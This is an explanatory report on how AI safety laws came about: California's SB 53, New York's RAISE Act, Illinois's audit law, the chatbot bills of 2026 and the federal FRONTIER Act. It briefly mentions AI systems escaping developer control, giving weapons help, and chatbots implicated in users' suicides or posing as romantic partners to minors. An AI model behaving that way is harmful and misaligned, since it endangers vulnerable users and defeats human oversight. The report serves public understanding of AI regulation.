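After vetoing Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a group of experts, who gave Wiener much of the material for a new bill, SB 53. It became law in September 2025. New York then replaced most of its own, stricter bill with California's text, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted a similar law that adds a requirement for outside audits. All three laws require the largest AI companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Anthropic had asked for much the same in 2024, when California's legislators wanted to require more of companies.

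### The working group's report

Three people led Newsom's working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener later described two of the group's members as opponents of his vetoed bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished it in June.

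Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies know far more about the dangers of their models than outsiders do. They took no position on any bill, but said the state should make companies publish more of what they know and let independent assessors check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on smoking. They also cited an index on which major AI developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks.

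They wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, cybersecurity and pre-release testing. They suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They said accident reporting should at first cover only a short, clearly defined list of harms, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials. They also said outside assessors should be free of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

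The report also helped address one of Newsom's objections. In his veto message, he had asked for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. The group described what had changed since the veto, including OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Newsom could now sign a law on catastrophic risks and say that he had waited for the evidence.

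*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, noted that most of the recommendations resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but the group had avoided any serious discussion of legal liability. By following the report, Wiener could leave out SB 1047's liability for disasters, the part of his old bill that companies disliked most.

### From two clauses to a full bill

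Wiener had introduced SB 53 before the report was ready. He explained in an interview on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that he began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the public computing cluster CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and planned to consider additions once the group had finished. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that some safety advocates were disappointed. The Senate passed this short version 37–0, so the most important changes came in the second house, as they had with SB 1047.

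The California Legislature's floor analysis (2025) lists three groups as the bill's "source". Two of them, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on laws for the most advanced AI, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The change was smaller than it looks, because Nathan Calvin, formerly the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, was now Encode's general counsel.

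On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a full safety bill. Its findings copied several sentences from the working group's report almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key tools, but SB 53's version of the sentence left out third-party evaluations. The bill did not require audits at that point.

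A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added a requirement for independent audits. Auditors would check every year whether a company was following its own safety plan, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The committee cited the audits in New York's RAISE Act as support, but it relied on an earlier version of that bill. New York's legislators had removed the audits before they passed it.

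### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 sorts developers into two tiers. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to accidents. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

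SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 1047 also covered "other harms of comparable severity," a clause that SB 53 omits.

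All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Employees who work on these risks may report serious dangers to the attorney general without punishment, even if the company has broken no law.

Developers below the revenue limit must publish much less. Wiener said in an interview that they must disclose a summary of their safety policies, but the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists only a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, formats, intended uses and restrictions on use.

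SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard. Wiener accepted in the same interview that a company could have no safety policy as long as it said so publicly, and he expected embarrassment to prevent this. He may have conceded too much, since the text requires a large developer to write and follow a framework, though a company could probably comply with a framework that commits it to little.

### Where the clauses came from

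SB 53 took its computing threshold, CalCompute and the idea of a published safety plan from SB 1047. The working group's influence is clearest in its incident reporting system. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too. They also warned that any threshold would go out of date, and SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year.

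The frameworks came from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published similar policies, and Encode AI (2025) promoted the bill as a way to turn such voluntary commitments into law. A company may use its existing *system card*, the report that developers commonly publish with a new model, to meet the duty to report on each release. Compliance should therefore be cheap for a company that already does these things, and the main difference is that it can no longer quietly stop doing them.

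When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it told the committee that without a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The argument is good, but it also suited Anthropic, which already met most of the requirements and wanted its competitors to meet them too.

The influence of lobbying is harder to trace, and the revenue threshold is the best-documented case. In July the committee set it at $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in a proposal for transparency rules. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted that advice in their letter asking for amendments. Legislators kept the revenue threshold anyway and raised it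 to $500 million.

SB 53 also met four requests from Anthropic that legislators had wholly or mostly refused in 2024: 15 days to report incidents, no duty on cloud companies to check large customers, no open-ended category of harms, and narrower protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic didn't necessarily write the clauses, since Wiener had his own reason to drop anything that might lead to another veto.

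OpenAI had less success. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice on AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict. It does not mention the European code.

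### The late cuts

Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably in late August and early September.

| Subject | After the July hearing | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue limit for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
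| Risks from internal use of models | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

The smaller penalty may not deter much. For any company above the revenue limit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, although a company could commit several violations. The new rule on theft is harder to defend, because a company does not have to report a stolen model until someone has been hurt, and officials can do most about the theft before then. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

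The loss of audits and of protection for contractors also made each other worse. Transformer pointed out that without auditors, the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company had broken its promises. The outside specialists whom companies often hire to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour now had less protection if they spoke up.

No public record shows who asked for each cut. Adam Billen of Encode testified at the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Unlike in 2024, the governor's staff helped settle the text before the final vote, which made a veto much less likely.

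Committee member Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken a position. Wiener answered that he couldn't speak for them. Anthropic supported the bill, but the committee's list of supporters and opponents did not include Google, Meta or OpenAI. The trade associations thanked Wiener for his changes and kept asking for more, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which they did not get. The committee approved the bill 12–1. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

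### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its full form. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have required them to write safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

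Much of the RAISE Act came from SB 1047. The act's maximum penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, were the same as SB 1047's for the cheapest model that bill covered. Bores and Gounardes left out CalCompute and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and during the session they also dropped outside audits and special protection for whistleblowers.

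Encode, which had sponsored both of Wiener's bills, also worked on the RAISE Act. New York has no formal label for outside groups that propose bills, so it is harder there than in California to tell how much of the text they supplied. The Act's resemblance to SB 1047 is weak evidence of Encode's role, because anyone could have copied the vetoed bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not act until December. By then Newsom had signed California's law, which Anthropic supported, so she could offer it as a replacement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reported that she threatened either to replace the whole bill with California's text or to veto it. In a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate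 specificity".

Legislators lost their two most important provisions. The amended act replaces the test based on computing costs with California's revenue threshold. According to City & State New York, the old test would have covered heavily funded companies with little revenue, as well as Chinese developers, which tend to earn less. The amended act also no longer bars the release of an unsafe model. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million.

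In return, legislators improved on California's text in several places. They kept the 72-hour deadline and required companies to report any incident they reasonably believe has happened. They also required safety plans to explain in detail how a company "handles" its risks, while California's text says "approaches." A company could satisfy California's wording by describing its general attitude, so the change may matter if a court has to interpret the law.

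A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write regulations. This may be the legislators' most valuable gain, because the office can add detail to the law without another vote, while California's agencies can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Gounardes presented the result as a victory over technology and venture capital interests that were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". Safety groups sponsored SB 53, so his complaint is only partly fair. But California's legislators had cut the bill to satisfy its opponents, and Hochul's offer would have brought those cuts to New York without the companies having to win them again. Bores argued that the compromise proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

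### Illinois and its audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

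The drafters of SB 315 took most of its text from the two earlier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. SB 315 adds stronger duties for companies to handle employees' reports internally. It also stops cities and counties from regulating any AI, while SB 53 stops local governments only from regulating frontier models.

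The Illinois act's main addition is the audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislators had included audits in SB 1047 and removed them from SB 53. Illinois may not have taken the idea from California, however, because in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues mentioned an Illinois bill with annual audits.

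The Secure AI Project favoured outside checks. *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* quotes its policy director, Scott Wisor, complaining that under existing practice "the AI companies grade their own homework". His comment is not evidence that the group wrote the clause.

The audits will probably make false claims riskier, because an outsider will now compare a company's published promises with its records. But the auditor mainly tests whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, a kind of commercial tie that Bommasani and colleagues thought an assessor should not have. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors work under detailed professional standards that AI auditing still lacks. California's committee had wanted to give the industry until 2030 to develop such standards.

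Illinois will allow two years less. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A federal law could override those duties before the first audit.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
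| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | None | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

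### SB 813 and private certification

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a rival bill, SB 813, which followed a proposal from Fathom. Fathom is a nonprofit that wants independent private bodies to do much of the regulating of AI.

Under SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed these bodies, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Applicants would have had to show how they would judge the safety of AI systems and stay independent of the companies they judged. Developers could then have sought certification voluntarily from a licensed body, which would have set the standards, tested developers against them and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting them. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their systems.

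Under Fathom's plan, a specialist body could have rewritten technical rules every few months, which a legislature cannot do. The plan's legal protection would also have given companies a strong reason to accept stricter standards than they would choose for themselves. The Uniform Law Commission had tried something similar with the voluntary consensus standards in its privacy act.

Certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The attorney general could have revoked a careless certifier's licence, but perhaps only after its mistakes had hurt people, who would then have found it harder to sue the developer. SB 813 would have rewarded companies with relief from lawsuits, the threat of which SB 1047 had used to make them careful.

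The working group did not take up the idea. Bommasani and colleagues thought that verified good practice might reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, but the only legal protection they discussed was for independent researchers who test AI models, which they distinguished in a footnote from proposals to protect developers.

SB 813 stalled in the Senate in 2025, and SB 53 became law without SB 813's system of certificates or protection from lawsuits. Illinois has since given private auditors a more limited job. They will check whether developers meet the duties in the state's act, but they will not write the standards.

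## The competing chatbot bills of 2026

Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on *companion chatbots*, AI programs that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, with Democrats introducing slightly more than half. Several of the bills shared long passages, and Google supported at least three of them. Consumer groups wrote a much stricter model bill, which no state is known to have enacted.

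### California's SB 243

Unlike SB 53, SB 243 had no outside sponsor. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) calls it "author-sponsored". Its lead author, Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, took up the issue as parents were suing AI companies over their children's suicides.

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) summarizes the law's requirements. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. It may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must refer users in distress to a crisis line. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. From July 2027, it must report its crisis referrals to the state every year. People harmed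 by a violation can sue.

An earlier version of Padilla's bill was broader, exempting only customer service bots, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law also exempts tools that businesses use only for operations, research or technical help, video game characters that talk only about the game, and some voice assistants. Legislators also dropped compliance checks by independent third parties.

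Governing's *California Lawmakers Aim to Protect Kids From AI Chatbots* reported that a national paediatricians' association and several online safety groups withdrew their support for the bill over these changes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on large technology companies, said legislators had accepted the industry's edits and ignored her group's. The project moved its support to a rival bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have made companies prevent a much longer list of harms to minors. Newsom vetoed that bill the day he signed SB 243.

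Haworth's complaint about the compliance checks is stronger than the one about the exemptions, because a bot that tells shoppers what is in stock poses little danger and the exemption for voice assistants does not cover one that sustains a relationship with its user. The changes also failed to satisfy the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which welcomed the narrower scope but still opposed the bill. Padilla said he would have liked to keep everything in his first draft, but that the compromises were essential to passing any rules.

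### Where the 2026 bills came from

NPR traced bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington to SB 243. Transformer found that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled Oregon's SB 1546 but added protections for companies. The bills' texts support parts of both accounts, because the drafters took different clauses from different sources.

Nearly all the bills require disclosure, crisis referrals and extra protection for minors, duties that go back to California. Oregon and Washington also adapted the reporting rule in California's SB 243 so that companies publish the figures themselves, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) requires disclosure when a reasonable user "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human, the same phrase SB 243 uses.

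But Nebraska's bill also shares a passage, absent from SB 243, with the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). Both bills list, in the same order and nearly the same words, four kinds of statement that companies must stop a chatbot from making to minors: claims to be sentient or human, simulated emotional dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of romances between adults and minors.

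Nebraska's drafters could not have copied this from Oregon's enacted law. Senator Eliot Bostar introduced LB 1185 on 21 January 2026, and Oregon's bill followed on 2 February (FastDemocracy, *Relating to artificial intelligence companions*, 2026). One group of drafters may have seen the other's work before it was introduced, or both may have used a third text.

The definitions separate the bills more clearly:

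- California and Washington cover systems that are *capable* of sustaining a human-like relationship.
- Oregon covers systems that *behave* like companions. They remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. This approach comes from a New York law of 2025.
- Nebraska and Colorado cover any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning a publicly available system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) and the Nebraska bill used almost identical wording for this when legislators introduced them.

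Hawaii's bill, SB 3001, began in the same group as Nebraska's and Colorado's. By mid-March it listed the same six exemptions as Nebraska's bill, in the same order and almost the same words. The list appears in a letter from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which the legislature published with testimony from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). A match this long is good evidence of a common draft. Transformer was therefore right that the bills were connected, but the Nebraska, Colorado and Hawaii bills did not follow Oregon's on the central question of which chatbots they covered.

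### Which chatbots the definitions cover

Of the six exemptions, critics object most to the one for any chatbot that is a feature within another application, website or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". Applying Nebraska's bill, as Bostar introduced it, to three products shows the exemption's effect.

A general assistant with its own app, such as ChatGPT, is probably covered because the public can use it and it does everything else through conversation. Google might argue that Gemini falls under the exemption for voice-activated assistants on consumer devices, since it serves as one on many phones. California's version of that exemption applies only to stand-alone devices. Gemini inside Google Docs would be exempt as a feature of a word processor.

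A chatbot inside a social network is exempt, however intimate its conversations are. Instagram mostly shows people photographs and videos, so Meta's chatbot there is a feature within a program that is not itself a conversational service. If the last words of the exemption were read as describing the feature instead of the program around it, the exemption would hardly ever apply, because an embedded chatbot is itself a conversational service, and courts avoid readings that leave a clause without effect.

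A companion app such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is covered. Conversation is the whole product.

| Product | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Nebraska LB 1185, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant in its own app | Uncertain | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Covered if it can sustain a relationship | Covered if it behaves like a companion | Exempt |
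| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Nebraska's text is weaker than Oregon's in some ways and stronger in others. Oregon's law may not cover a general assistant like ChatGPT unless the assistant also starts conversations about the user's feelings. Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in 2025, had confided in ChatGPT, according to NPR. Oregon's law covers social networks better than Nebraska's because it has no exemption for embedded chatbots.

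The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed an exemption for embedded features that would not apply to social media platforms or to anything designed to simulate emotional companionship. The exemption would cover the assistant in a word processor but not the chatbot on Instagram.

### Google's part

The clearest evidence of what Google wanted comes from Hawaii, where Nahelani Parsons testified for the company on 10 February 2026. She supported SB 3001 and attached a list of amendments, which the legislature published in the same file as *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The table compares five of her requests with the bill already before Nebraska's legislature and with Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), the version the governor signed in July.

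| Google's request in Hawaii | Nebraska's bill, as introduced in January | Hawaii's final act |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours, not every hour | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Protect only users with accounts | Account holders only, for most protections | Account holders only |
| Leave out AI built into other products | Exempt | No exemption, but the act covers only companions |
| No private right of action | None | None |
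| A year to prepare | Until July 2027 | In effect at once |

Google had a sensible reason to request an exemption for built-in AI. Google Maps uses AI to help people find places, and its users don't need an hourly reminder that it isn't human. But the same exemption would also cover a companion bot built into a social network.

Nebraska's bill already contained all five things that Google asked Hawaii for. The Nebraska text therefore probably suited Google well, but this doesn't show that Google wrote it, since the company could have modeled its requests elsewhere on a bill it liked. The Hawaii requests also suggest that Google did not write the bill introduced there, since a company rarely needs five amendments to its own draft.

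The transcript in Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026) shows that Senator Brad von Gillern, who had just received a letter from the trade association TechNet, asked Bostar, "Did they bring you the bill?" Bostar answered that it began with "my own interest in the subject" and that he had then worked with the industry on the right wording. He didn't say who had written the first text. Google's lobbyist, Tim Hruza, thanked him for conversations "since its introduction", and Bostar offered an amendment that his office had worked out with industry and others.

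The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists no opponents. Legislators put the chatbot provisions into LB 525, a bill on farm data. All 49 members voted for it, and it became law on 17 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026). CCIA has since recommended the law to other states.

Google also supported the Arizona bill. It said in Hawaii and Nebraska that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry and that Google already took many of the required precautions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked with legislators on individual provisions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project replied that technology lobbyists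 typically supply complete bills and then recruit other groups to make it look as if the bills have local support.

The testimony in Hawaii and Nebraska is strong evidence that Google asked for particular clauses, but only weak evidence that it supplied a complete draft. NPR's finding that many bills had "heavy input from the tech industry" could describe either. The evidence is much clearer for Virginia's privacy law, since the legislator who introduced it said an Amazon lobbyist had given him the bill. Still, a company can get most of what it wants from a few clauses. The exemption for embedded chatbots and the bar on private suits take up only a few lines of Nebraska's bill.

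Google had a direct interest in those clauses. The family of Jonathan Gavalas sued the company in March 2026. Gavalas, a Florida man, had died by suicide after forming a relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google said the chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots. Hawaii's act does not stop such suits under ordinary law, but it bars anyone from using the act itself "to support a private right of action under any other law". This may make it harder for an injured family to cite a violation of the act as proof that a company was careless.

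The state attorney general's department, not Google, prompted one of the changes in Hawaii. The first version of SB 3001 restricted human-like statements to minors, much as the Oregon and Nebraska bills did. The department warned that terms such as "emotional dependence" were vague and that the restrictions might violate the First Amendment, and legislators followed its recommendation to delete them. The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, then opposed the bill, partly because a chatbot could still pose as a child's romantic partner. Google had praised that part of the bill. Oregon kept its restrictions, so a court may yet have to decide whether they violate the First Amendment.

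Hawaii's senators also added limits on advertising and on using personal data to keep people chatting. TechNet and NetChoice objected that such rules belonged in a general privacy law, and CCIA (2026) wrote to oppose the bill on 1 April. Google belongs to both NetChoice and CCIA, but it had supported an earlier version of the bill in February. The final act leaves out the data rules and replaces the broad definition with one much like Oregon's.

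### The People-First Chatbot Bill

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay published their model bill in January 2026, taking wording from existing laws and bills where they could. The bill defines a chatbot as any automated system that produces information in a way that simulates conversation, and it does not exempt chatbots inside other products. It protects adults as well as children. Companies could not use people's chats to choose advertisements. They also could not train their models on what minors type, and would need consent to train on what adults type. They would have to check their chatbots for risks every month.

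The bill's most far-reaching section declares that chatbots are products and makes a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company "exercised all reasonable care". This is strict liability, one of the options that the American Law Institute is considering in its AI project. Under ordinary product law, an injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective. The bill's liability section does not mention defects, so it may go further.

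Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself. Under Nebraska's bill, only the attorney general could enforce the rules, with penalties of at most $500,000 per company. Her parents could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show what the company should have done differently. Under the People-First bill, they would need to show only that the chatbot caused the injury. EPIC and its partners compare this to liability for a charger that starts a fire. The comparison works well for a company that designed its chatbot to keep lonely people talking, but it is harder to apply when many things contributed to a death. The bill leaves courts to decide how large a part the chatbot must have played.

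Companies' objections to weaker bills apply more strongly to this one. At the Nebraska hearing, the trade group Tech Nebraska said private suits would bring "costly and unpredictable litigation" and drive start-ups away, the same argument companies make about privacy laws. NetChoice complained that Hawaii's definition might cover tutoring tools and customer service bots even with its six exemptions, and the People-First definition has no such exemptions.

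Aidgentic, a small company that builds AI tools for other businesses, made the best objection in Hawaii. It said it should not be liable for flaws in a model that OpenAI or Google had trained, because it could not fix them. The People-First bill would make anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot liable for injuries. Product law has long held shops liable in a similar way, but a shop can often recover its losses from the manufacturer. A small AI company could recover its losses from the model's developer only if their contract allowed it or a court extended the rule to cover it.

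The model bill's endorsers include National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also helped write the app store age-check act. The bill's most recent progress was in New Jersey, where an Assembly committee voted on 19 October 2026 to advance A5607. EPIC says A5607 is based on the model, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified for it. Legislators had introduced earlier versions in Arizona and Vermont, but neither state had enacted a chatbot law by June.

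### The states with chatbot laws

At least twelve states had laws on chatbots that talk to consumers by late 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven in June, and Hawaii's governor signed SB 3001 on 14 July. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah as having passed chatbot laws in 2025, which brings the total to fifteen.

The source of nine of the twelve laws is reasonably clear, at least for the definition of a covered chatbot:

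- California wrote its own text, and Washington followed it closely.
- New York wrote its own definition. Oregon used a similar one and combined it with duties adapted from California. Hawaii's final act has nearly the same definition as Oregon's.
- Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use the broad definition of a conversational service. Nobody has publicly identified its first author. NPR's account of Iowa's bill as modelled on SB 243 can still be right about its duties.

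The laws in the other three states, Connecticut, Georgia and Rhode Island, have the same general outline as the rest, but that is too little to show what their drafters copied. Transformer grouped Georgia's bill with Nebraska's but noted that Georgia's had no exemption for chatbots inside other services.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. California, Oregon and Washington let injured people sue, while Nebraska and Hawaii do not. Oregon's law lets them recover at least $1,000 for each violation, yet nobody publicly testified against it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). The law's narrow definition may explain why, since companies whose assistants probably fall outside it had less reason to fight over who could sue.

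## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the full text of Anthropic's draft federal bill on frontier AI, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let a court block a dangerous AI model at the government's request, and it would override parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, and many AI safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker.

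### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more members from each party supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the draft's three-year bar on state laws about AI development, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

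The draft required large developers to hire licensed evaluators, which it called independent verification organizations. These organizations were the draft's main institution, and the idea for them came from outside Congress. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, says they and their colleagues developed this model. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the draft's audits to the bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. Both accounts can be right, since the Illinois bill made audits compulsory and Fathom proposed licensing the evaluators. SB 813 at first gave legal immunity to developers, but the FRONTIER Act gives it to evaluators instead, unless an evaluator's wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone.

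On 23 July the six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, crediting "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill, but names none of them. Fathom also thanked the two lead authors for inviting scrutiny and making changes. Comparing the June and July texts shows what changed, but not who asked for each change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it was still before Congress when Anthropic's draft leaked.

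The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each with the duties of the tier below it and some of its own:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.
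- A *large* frontier developer has also, over the past three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A *very large* frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed evaluator.

The spending test would cover companies that have spent heavily before selling much, which California's $500 million revenue test can miss. But a laboratory with almost no sales would still avoid the heavier duties, because a company has to meet both tests. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act also requires companies to report the theft of a model even if nobody is hurt.

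An auditor, as in Illinois, checks only whether a company followed its own plan, while an evaluator judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company still chooses and pays its evaluator, but the department may license only evaluators that are independent of the AI industry. It must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved prove unsafe, unless the evaluator had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

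A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for evaluators. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because officials could update these standards without a new law. But the under secretary could only raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing.

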